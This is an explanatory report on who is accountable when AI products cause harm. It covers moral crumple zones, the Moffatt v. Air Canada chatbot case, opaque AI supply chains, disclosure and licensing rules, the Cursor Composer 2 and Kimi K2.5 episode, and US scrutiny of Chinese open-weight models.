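When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had limited control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the operator protects the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver from the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' errors. Elish emphasises that the pilots had little practice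 at flying by hand because of automation, and then had to take control in an emergency. An article on AIhub adds that such operators also do the corrective work that prevents most failures, for which the AI gets the credit.

D could easily create a crumple zone. Suppose the bank hires a clerk to approve B's recommendations, gives her a few seconds for each, and doesn't show her the model's reasons. On paper, a human now makes every decision. If it turns out that the translator was wrongly refused, D can discipline the clerk and continue as before. A label that listed the clerk's job title as the contact for complaints would direct the translator's anger at the person least able to do anything about it. For the same reason, an entry for a "senior person accountable", like the one in British public records, helps only if that person has the authority to change or stop the system.

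Blame can also shift from people to the machine. In 2019 the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham used the term "agency laundering" for cases where someone causes this shift. A party launders its agency by giving a task to a technology and letting the technology prevent others from demanding an account of the bad results. One of their examples is Facebook's advertising tool, which in 2017 offered advertisers the category "Jew hater". Software had built the category from what users typed into their profiles. But Facebook had decided to let software suggest categories, so the software's role did not explain why nobody at the company had checked them. Agency laundering differs from a responsibility gap because a responsible party exists and is using the machine to avoid questions.

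### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small claim in British Columbia tested whether a company can shift responsibility to its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy excluded applications made after travel. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but said the same message linked to the correct page.

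*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, reports that the airline denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, without explaining why. In the tribunal's own paraphrase, this made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything there. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract for its flights, but that defence failed because the airline never produced the relevant part. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

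The airline blamed the computer and disclaimed liability by contract, which are two of Nissenbaum's barriers, and also tried to make the customer responsible for the mistake. All three attempts failed, even against a customer without a lawyer, but this is weak evidence of how harder cases will go. Hedley (2024) describes the ruling as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list of legal academics. The tribunal did not examine how the chatbot came to give the wrong answer, and inferred a lack of reasonable care from the inconsistency on the website. Negligence would be much harder to establish in the case of the unforeseeable currency rule.

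A customer may not need to know everyone behind a chatbot to hold a company responsible for its error. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision does not mention who built it. Moffatt still won because Air Canada was known to have sold the tickets and was legally responsible for the error.

### When accountability is impossible

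Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, think that the literature has been too hopeful in treating failures of accountability as obstacles to remove. They look for conditions under which nobody can be accountable at all, however hard people try. They coded 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and arrived at 20 conditions in nine categories. These fall into three clusters:

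| Cluster | Examples of conditions |
|---|---|
| Structural | Responsibility spreads across companies; the law cannot reach the actor; the person formally in charge has no authority to intervene |
| Technological | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to a decision; the system works faster than people can supervise it; oversight decays as models and staff change |
| Normative | Companies pass blame to others; users treat the system as a person; profit takes priority over accountability |

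The conditions reinforce one another. Competition, for example, gives companies a reason to keep their models secret, which makes the models harder to supervise. Another condition came up in the interviews but not in the papers. Many people who build or operate AI systems don't know that accountability standards for their work exist, so another standard would not reach them.

Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a scale. At one end, accountability is practically achievable with existing measures. For example, if nobody inside B knows who is in charge of checking training records, B can appoint someone. Most conditions are in the middle, where accountability is achievable in theory but would require new rules or different incentives. Fines that exceed the profits from careless work might make companies careful, but the companies that benefit from the current arrangement will resist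 them. At the far end, accountability is conceptually unachievable because the only candidate is an AI system, which lacks the capacities that accountability presupposes. It cannot experience punishment or remorse, and no reform will change that. The remaining options are to hold humans liable regardless of fault or to restrict where such systems operate.

This scale is more useful than the paper's title and weakens its claim. If better rules would resolve most of the conditions, then "regardless of effort" is true only under the current arrangement. The conceptually impossible end of the scale concerns holding the AI system itself to account, but a company behind the system can explain itself and pay damages without feeling remorse. One interviewee makes the same point about dogs, saying that if one bites you, you sue its owner.

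The evidence is also fairly thin. The interviews came from a broader project and included no questions specifically about these conditions. The framework has been tested only once, on an unusually autonomous AI agent whose operator was at first unknown, and it detected 17 of the 20 conditions.

### Three kinds of gap

The term "responsibility gap" now covers several problems with different remedies. Herman Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), considers the concept defective and would replace it with two others, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. To decide what a label can do, it helps to separate three kinds of gap. In an identity gap, nobody knows who acted. In a control gap, who acted is known, but that party lacked control. In a capacity gap, none of the candidates could bear responsibility.

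If D's app showed no company names, the original loan case would contain an identity gap. B would still be to blame for the refusal and D would still owe the translator an answer, but she would not know that either company was involved. Many hands and secrecy produce gaps like this, and so does the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see who else takes part. A label helps directly here because it can state the fact she lacks.

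The currency rule is a control gap. The app could correctly list A, B and D, with registered names, versions and working email addresses, and the translator could write to all of them. B could truthfully show her that it tested carefully, and D could truthfully show her its contract with B. She would know who was involved, but none of them would be at fault. To get compensation, she would need a legal rule that makes D or B pay without fault, or a binding promise from one of them. The label could include that promise ("Bank D answers for every decision in this app") to tell her she has a claim, but the claim itself would come from the contract or the law.

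A capacity gap needs yet another response. Suppose the app told the translator only "Decision made by LoanAssist 3". Naming the model, which can't compensate her, might mislead her into thinking the matter ends there. Usually a company is responsible for the model, and the capacity gap disappears once she learns which one, so the real problem was identity. The capacity gap is genuine if B and D have both been dissolved while the software keeps running on someone's server. No label can then name a responsible party, because none exists. A legislator could prevent this by requiring insurance that outlasts the company before lenders can use such systems, and the translator would then claim from the insurer.

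## How do supply chains of AI services make the responsible company hard to find?

A customer may be unable to find out who acted even when no company is hiding anything, because each firm behind an AI product may not know who supplied the part before its own or who uses the part after it. Cobbe and colleagues explain how this happens. They argue that accountability research has concentrated on what happens inside one organisation, while important AI systems increasingly depend on several organisations joined by flows of data.

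### Many firms, one result

Software companies have long built other people's components into their products, but they used to ship the finished result. Now each supplier often runs its component on its own computers, and the product works only while all the components do. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a home thermostat that uses data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other organisations own. These organisations may not have decided to work together, and may not even know about each other.

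The companies in an AI supply chain depend on one another unequally. A large provider loses little when one customer leaves, while that customer may have built its whole business on the provider's service, so the provider can usually set the terms. Faults also spread from supplier to customer. If a facial recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, every application that uses it has the same weakness. The application's developer may notice only some odd behaviour and struggle to work out which supplier caused it.

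The chain can also change from one request to the next. Software that detects a face in a video might send the image to a second company's service to identify the person, and the result might trigger an alert in a third company's system. If no face appears, the other two companies are not involved. A complete list of participants may therefore exist only afterwards. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies her as being in crisis, and her passing complaint leads to a formal report. A different classification would have sent her message through other components. Neumann and Singh expect AI agents to make this variation more common, because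 agents can choose their tools while they work.

Although products draw on more firms, their supply chains converge on a few large suppliers. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues named Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own data centres, sell access to models, and sell the storage and hosting that other AI companies need. One of them can appear three times in a single chain, for example by hosting a small AI firm, selling a service to another supplier and hosting the finished app. Knowing that the same companies recur mainly helps a regulator work out how far a failure would spread, and does less to show which company is responsible.

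### Following one loan application

A company can often see only a short way along its supply chain, a limit called the accountability horizon. According to Cobbe and colleagues, a company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but it may know nothing about the rest.

When the translator applies to Bank D, the bank's app sends her income, debts and payment history to Cloud host C's servers. Firm B's version of Lab A's model runs on those servers and recommends refusing her application, and the answer is sent back to the app.

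| Company | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Bank D | The application, the answer and its contract with B | B's lending records, and A's involvement unless B mentions it |
| Cloud host C | B's account, the traffic from D and the computing used | Whether the model's answers are right |
| Firm B | Its own records and tests, A's published documents and its contract with D | The translator, and whether anyone at D reads the refusals |
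| Lab A | Roughly how often people download its model | B, C, D and the translator |

Cobbe and colleagues conclude that such blind spots undermine the risk assessments that many AI laws and proposals rely on. A proper assessment requires knowing how one company built the system and how another uses it, and often nobody knows both.

A sees the least because its model is open-weight and B could download it without telling anyone. If A had rented out the model through an API, it would at least have had B's account details, although AI services typically do little to check who their customers are or what they intend. B can examine and test the model's parameters because the weights are open, but Neumann and Singh point out that the software around an open model can remain a black box. D gains little from A's openness because it reaches the model only through B's service. It may not even learn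 that A is involved, since some sellers conceal their base model.

A company could see more of its supply chain by checking its customers' identity and purposes, as banks do, or by tracking data as it moves between firms. The EU's highest court has confirmed that people in the EU may ask a company who received their personal data, although a company that doesn't know the recipients' names can give categories instead. If D were an EU bank, the translator could probably learn about B or C this way, but not about A, because A published a model and never received her data.

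The problem has persisted since Cobbe and colleagues described it. In November 2026, Microsoft and organisations from several industries launched an initiative on AI transparency for businesses. Microsoft (2026) acknowledged in the announcement that organisations can observe much of the activity around AI models but often cannot reconstruct what happens after a request is sent.

### Control without liability

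A supplier's contracts can make its responsibility even harder to establish. Cobbe and colleagues describe standard terms that combine the software industry's usual disclaimers of liability with a right to change, withdraw or cancel the service at will. A company that sold software on disc in the 1990s could do little to change it afterwards, but a company that runs its model as a service can replace it overnight or cut a customer off. B's terms might let B replace the lending model without asking D and still leave D responsible for every decision.

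Contracts can obscure which company is responsible under European data protection law. The law places the main duties on the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor", which only follows the controller's instructions. AI providers typically claim in their contracts to be processors, even when they use customers' data to improve their own services, where they are probably controllers. The EU's highest court gives more weight to what a company does than to its contract, but the facts emerge only after someone brings a case or a regulator investigates.

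Some providers also contract out the cleaning and labelling of training data to firms in other countries, where wages are lower and labour or privacy protection is weaker. This saves money, but it also makes that work harder for regulators in the customers' countries to oversee.

Cobbe and colleagues argue persuasively from contracts, technology and examples, but they did not measure how often companies try and fail to trace a fault through their suppliers.

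Interviews suggest that AI engineers also see their own responsibility as limited. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 of them in industry, open-source projects and universities for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Responsible AI guidelines ask engineers to consider how a system might cause harm, but the interviewees often thought this was outside their power, their abilities or their job. They built modules that other people can use without knowing what is inside, and tended to leave harms to whoever came before or after them in the chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues conclude from this in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that developers may take responsibility only for the components they directly control and ignore harm elsewhere.

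Twenty-seven interviews can show that this attitude exists but not how common it is. The attitude is also partly reasonable, because nobody could build large software systems if every engineer had to understand every part. An engineer at A can fairly say that lending is B's business, but B's engineers cannot say the same about the gap in B's own records. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly redirect blame to another. It adds that a company's reputation can suffer from a fault elsewhere in the chain. That gives D some reason to question B before buying.

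### A map made from public documents

Outsiders might be able to map the whole supply chain even if the companies in it can't see all of it. Cen and colleagues define the organisational AI supply chain as a network of organisations. A link runs from one organisation to another when the first supplies something that materially enables the second's AI work, such as a model, data, chips, computing or money. Other links, such as partnerships, have no direction.

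The network also contains cycles, where the links from a company lead back to it, so each company in the cycle is both upstream and downstream of the others. For example, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI. OpenAI in turn committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

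Cen and colleagues started from 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. They searched Google month by month for news, press releases and company blogs published from November 2022 to October 2026, then used a language model to extract the relationships each document described. Their dataset covers over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. Of 50 randomly chosen relationships they tried to check against the sources, 45 were correct on all five details examined, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked.

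The most connected tenth of the companies account for about 80% of the relationships, and this concentration has tended to rise. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are the most connected. These findings broadly support what Cobbe and colleagues said about consolidation, although a search that starts from large model providers is bound to find many links to them.

Some entries show how a reseller can make the original supplier hard to see. According to one, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. According to another, IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger model, so a business that hired IBM may be relying on OpenAI. The map also shows that these arrangements can change quickly. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues wrote that customers could reach OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft's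 cloud, but the newer dataset lists OpenAI's models on Google's cloud as well.

The main weakness is that public documents omit some relationships. A confidential contract appears in the data only if somebody reports it. About 80% of the relationships that the search found appeared in only one document in a given month, so the search could have missed many of them if that one document had not been written. The sources are also mostly in English, and press releases can exaggerate a partnership.

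In the loan example, the map would probably include A if A is a large lab. It would miss the link from A to B, because B downloaded the model and had no deal to announce. It would include B's contract with D only if someone had publicised it. Cen and colleagues hope that such maps will help show where in the chain regulation would work best, and this seems right for large shared suppliers. But the map best covers the companies that were already easiest to find. It also covers relationships between organisations, so it can't show which model produced a particular decision.

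### Compliant parts, discriminatory whole

Even a complete list of suppliers may not show which of them caused a harm. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution in AI Hiring Applications* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) examines software that employers use to screen job applicants. One vendor's program extracts information from each CV, another vendor's program ranks the applicants, and the employer sets the score they need for an interview.

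Simple arithmetic shows how this can go wrong. American employment guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, all equally qualified:

| Stage | Men remaining | Women remaining | Women's pass rate at this stage as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Ranking program | 500 | 405 | 90% |
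| Employer's threshold | 100 | 73 | 90% |

At each stage, the women's pass rate is comfortably above 80% of the men's. But 10% of the men and only 7.3% of the women get an interview, so the women's rate for the whole process is 73% of the men's, which fails the test.

Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a subtler version in which the components are built on different ideas of fairness. The parser ignores protected characteristics such as sex and race, the ranking program is designed for equal selection rates across groups, and the employer's threshold satisfies the four-fifths rule. Each party can say its part is fair, but the combination may still discriminate.

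An auditor who tests the components separately can therefore miss the problem. If someone does detect it, each company sees only its own part and may be unable to tell which part is to blame. Repair is difficult too, because the employer usually bears the legal responsibility but cannot alter the vendors' models, while the vendors cannot change the employer's threshold. (Some American applicants have sued a vendor directly.)

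The study reviews literature and law, and its example is an illustration rather than a measured case. Its claim that nobody could see enough to audit the combined system, even if all the parties cooperated, seems too strong. Sharma and Molamohammadi themselves recommend audits of the whole system. In the example above, the employer can detect the discrimination by counting who applied and who got an interview. Finding the cause is harder because it requires counts from every stage. They therefore also recommend records of which version and settings were used for each decision, and contracts that settle in advance who must fix what.

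In the loan case, D could likewise have noticed a problem by comparing its refusal rates for employed and self-employed customers with similar incomes. It did not need to know anything about A's model or B's records to do this.

### Whom regulators hold responsible

Most regulation places the duty on the business that puts the AI to use, which in the loan example is the bank. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that this will not work well on its own. They studied British rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services, along with the EU AI Act. Their argument runs:

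1. Holding a business responsible for a risk makes sense if it can both understand the risk and control it.
2. The companies that develop and adapt an AI system create many of its risks.
3. The business that uses the system often cannot discover those risks. Suppliers may keep them confidential or be unaware of them, and some risks appear only when the parts are combined.
4. So rules that bind only that business leave it answering for risks it can neither understand nor control.

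Regulators have so far been unsympathetic to this kind of excuse. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, and the Dutch data protection authority rejected the defence. Reed and colleagues don't want to excuse such organisations either, but they point out that the present rules may discourage firms from monitoring their AI closely, because monitoring creates evidence of what a firm knew.

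They would keep the bank primarily responsible but also bring its suppliers within the rules, for example through contracts. British financial rules already require firms that outsource certain functions to make the supplier disclose developments that could seriously affect its work, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data and premises. Outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms to financial firms. Under a similar rule for AI, D could buy B's model only if B agreed to report problems such as the gap in its lending records.

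Governments can also regulate suppliers directly. The British Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Reed and colleagues expect the major AI model suppliers to become candidates as banks come to rely on them. They also want rules that require companies to exchange much more information about risks, because a bank can't ask to be warned about risks it doesn't know exist.

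For the translator, better contracts and compulsory warnings would be much more useful than designation. B is probably too small to threaten the financial system, and the designation regime is meant to prevent widespread disruption, not to correct one customer's refusal. Reed and colleagues accept that foreign governments may object to Britain regulating their companies, and that different countries' rules could conflict. Microsoft funded the research. The proposal would give suppliers like Microsoft more duties but leave the main responsibility with their customers.

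### What suppliers disclose in practice

The best-known way to pass information downstream is the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019. For a single model, the card comes close to an accountability label. It begins with the developer's name, the model's version, date and licence, and where to send questions, then covers intended uses, test results for different groups and known limitations.

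*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that firms increasingly adopt documentation, guidelines and similar tools. But these tools are often poorly suited to particular applications. Cobbe and colleagues argue that such documents describe one point in the chain and are of limited help with the connections between companies. B could publish a card in which it names A's model and admits the shortage of self-employed borrowers. That would help D if somebody there read it, but D would not have to show it to the translator.

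Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, released in December 2025 by a Stanford-based team, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their leading models and business practices. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks.

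The scores have limitations. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the Stanford team compiled the other six. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind the index, also made several indicators stricter, so a company's score could fall even if it disclosed as much as before. Newer models have since replaced those scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Still, technical difficulty alone can't easily explain a range from 14 to 95, which Stanford HAI attributes mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

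A paying customer may also receive confidential information that the index doesn't cover. B downloaded A's model without a contract, so it must rely on what A publishes. But even if A had a perfect score, the translator wouldn't learn from it that her refusal came from A's model, because A doesn't know that either.

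## What happens when a product does not say whose model it runs?

Sometimes a company knows whose model its product runs but leaves the name out. Firm B could sell Bank D "our lending model" without mentioning Lab A, and the bank would have no reason to suspect anyone else was involved. Something similar happened in March 2026 with a popular tool for programmers.

### Composer 2

Cursor is an editor in which AI models write and change computer code. On 19 March its American maker, Anysphere, released Composer 2, a model for this work. Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), refers to "our model" and credits its improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large body of material, so a specialist could infer that there was an earlier model, which the announcement did not name.

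A developer who posts as Fynn found the underlying model's name within hours. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays outgoing requests. One request contained a model identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts at tasks. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it quickly did so again.

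More evidence came from Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that Du's team tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes, and found it identical to Kimi's. Du publicly asked one of Cursor's founders why the company was not respecting Kimi's licence or paying fees. Together with the identifier, the matching tokenizer left little doubt that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. The match alone would not prove it, because a company can copy a tokenizer and still train its own model from scratch. Statistical tests can compare the models more directly.

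Cursor admitted the connection within hours. Lee Robinson, its vice president for developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5 and estimated that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model. Co-founder Aman Sanger said it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, 2026). On 20 March Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor, saying it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

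The public learned of the connection largely by luck. If Cursor had renamed the identifier, as Fynn suggested it should have, or kept its earlier block in place, the intercepted request would not have revealed the connection. Someone who uses a chatbot in a bank's app is even less likely to find out this way, because the request that names the model normally goes from the bank's servers to the supplier's without passing through the customer's phone.

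### Whose model was it?

Fynn described Composer 2 as "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", which understates Cursor's work. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its research team compared possible base models on tests such as coding knowledge before choosing Kimi K2.5. The team then trained the model on a large dataset of mostly code, and afterwards used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in close imitations of real Cursor sessions. The second stage updated all the model's parameters, but the design, the tokenizer and the starting values of those parameters came from Moonshot.

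Robinson's estimate implies that Cursor used about three times as much computing on the model as Moonshot had. The figure is Cursor's own, and computing is a poor measure of responsibility. In the loan example, B's fine-tuning probably took a tiny fraction of the computing that A used for the base model, yet B caused the error. A fault in a base model can also survive a lot of later training, as developers found when they tried to remove the official line from Chinese base models.

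Both companies count as developers. (European law has its own test for when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider.) Anysphere developed Composer 2 and also sells it, so it should answer for the product. A truthful label could have been quite short:

> Anysphere developed and sells Composer 2 (March 2026) and handles all complaints at this address. It retrained the model from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 runs on Fireworks AI's platform.

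The last sentence matters because a programmer who saw only the name Kimi might assume her code was going to a company in China. A label that names only who trained a model can mislead people about who runs it, and vice versa.

If Composer 2 deletes a programmer's files, she complains to Cursor whatever the base model was, so the line about Kimi barely helps her seek redress. The line is more useful to a business that has rules about its suppliers, or to a security team that wants to look up known weaknesses in Kimi K2.5. It also affects who gets credit for the product's performance. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding test, against 44.2 for the previous version, but readers of the announcement could not tell how much of that gain came from Cursor's training and how much from starting with a strong model.

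Cursor later named the base model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on Cursor's website, Rush identifies it as Kimi K2.5 and thanks the team behind it. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor named the same Moonshot model as the base when it announced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, but that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Cursor's interface also showed the name. Many people who open the program will never read the announcement.

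### Licences as private naming rules

Du's complaint was based on a naming condition in Moonshot's licence. Moonshot lets anyone use, alter and sell its open models, but since 2025 it has required some commercial products to show the model's name. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the earlier Kimi K2, covers commercial products that use the model or anything derived from it. If such a product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, the company must "prominently display" the model's name on the product's interface. A forum thread, *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, quotes the same clause from the K2.5 licence, with the newer model's name.

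Cursor seems to have been well above the revenue threshold. BestHub, a technology site, puts Cursor's revenue at about $167 million a month and reports that Composer 2's interface showed no attribution. VentureBeat also suspects that Cursor may not have met the licence's terms at first. But a model's owner can agree different terms with a particular customer. If the partnership through Fireworks replaced the public licence, Cursor may have had no duty to display the name. Moonshot's statement doesn't resolve this, because it calls the use authorised without mentioning attribution.

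The licence for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, makes such exceptions explicit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page keeps the naming clause and both thresholds but exempts companies that reach the model through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner", meaning an approved hosting company. A company in Cursor's position could therefore leave the name out if its host was certified, and its users would know no more about the model's origin than before. The exemption is easier to explain if the clause exists to get Moonshot publicity in return for free use of its model than if it exists to inform users.

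K3's licence also requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their total revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) identifies this as the main change from the K2 licence. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that limit. Moonshot should learn from the agreements which large companies host its model, but it won't learn who the hosts' customers are or who has downloaded the model for internal use.

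Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who distributes the model, or a product or service that contains it, to prominently display "Built with Llama", regardless of the distributor's size. A company that uses Llama to make and release another model must also begin the new model's name with "Llama". If Cursor had built Composer 2 from Llama 4, it would have had to call it something like "Llama Composer 2". However, the words "Built with Llama" may appear on a website, interface, blog post or "about" page, or in product documentation, so a company can comply by putting them in a manual that most of its customers never open.

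Under either licence, everyone could have complied while the translator's screen showed only the bank's name. If A had released its model under the Kimi clause, B would not have had to display a notice, because it is a small firm whose product falls below both thresholds. D is much larger, but the clause applies to whoever obtains a copy of the model, and D only sends applications to a service that B provides. Under Meta's terms, B would have had to display the notice, but it could have done so in the technical documentation it gives to D.

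Even when a company clearly breaks such a clause, users cannot enforce it. A licence is an agreement between the model's owner and whoever takes the model, so generally only the owner can sue over a breach or withdraw permission. The owner's legal position is also uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's parameters. If it doesn't, the owner may have to rely on contract law, which is harder to use against someone who got the model from a third party.

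The owner may also prefer not to enforce the clause. Moonshot went from Du's public complaint to official congratulations within about a day, which was probably sensible for a company that wanted customers. Cursor users who thought the name should be on the screen had no say. The name also doesn't give users a claim against the owner, since Moonshot supplies its models "as is" and disclaims liability for what they produce. These clauses are better understood as a way to credit the owner than as accountability labels, though a journalist or regulator may still notice the name.

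### What three companies told Congress

Other American products besides Cursor also used Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had written to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and added the delivery company DoorDash to their inquiry in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff.

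IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

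The committees' first finding is that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is "hard to track". One reason is that users do not pay the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so a search of contracts or spending would miss these models. The committees' chairmen write in their foreword that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which is easier to find because it is physical, and which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

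DoorDash's answer suggests that the problem is partly a lack of disclosure. The company could count its 25 model families when Congress asked, but outsiders couldn't see that information. The problem is harder when the company using the model doesn't know its origin either. If B had renamed A's model, Bank D couldn't give Congress a correct answer until it had questioned B.

Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is across the economy, and the committees did not choose them at random. The committees also had a strong view of the subject. In the headline of their press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The company figures are more reliable than the headline because the companies supplied them and had little reason to exaggerate their use of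 Chinese models to a hostile committee.

One group of the report's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists two proposals that serve this aim: a standard for where models are sourced from and an "AI bill of materials". Software companies already produce bills of materials, which list a product's components, so that customers can check for faulty parts. The AI version would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. In the loan example, B would have to give D, the bank, a list that included A's base model, which would let D see one company further up its supply chain. The translator would see the list only if D published it or a court ordered D to hand it over. The list's accuracy would also depend on what each supplier knew and was willing to admit.

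The chairmen also want to use this information to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Such a ban depends on accurate lists, but it gives suppliers that want government business a reason to leave Chinese base models off their lists.

### Naming to discourage

Two days before the House report came out, Reuters wrote that the Trump administration was considering making American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. The story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, cites three people. The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the plan, which aimed to discourage reliance on Chinese models through what Reuters calls a "name and shame" campaign, without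 new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support within the administration or would become a formal rule.

Airbnb replied that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". It said its few Chinese models were all open-source and ran only through approved American service providers, which kept data and operations separate and protected. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that politicising trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances" and that Beijing opposes it. The embassy added that China would protect its businesses' lawful rights and interests.

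Airbnb's reply reasonably addresses the fear that guests' messages are going to China, and the House committees agree that running the models in the United States substantially reduces that risk. But the reply does not identify the model a guest is talking to. "Overwhelmingly" is also hard to interpret, because Airbnb could be counting models, requests or money spent. A free model that handles 80,000 exchanges a day would look small if Airbnb is counting money.

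The embassy's complaint about politics is partly justified. A rule meant to make companies accountable would apply to models from every country and would identify who is responsible for the product. The plan that Reuters describes would apply only to Chinese models. If A is a Chinese company, D would have to state on its website that it uses a Chinese model, but the translator would still not learn that B exists, although B's lending records caused her refusal. If A were American, D would not have to post anything, even though the translator would have suffered the same error.

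There is still a serious case for telling people about Chinese models in particular. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, calls disclosure an important step in managing the risks of their spread, according to 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The report says the plan is meant to inform customers, investors and policymakers. The House committees argue that a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of whoever trained it, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in Chinese models' behaviour and security. Evidence that Chinese models favour official positions, particularly in Chinese, gives some support to the first point.

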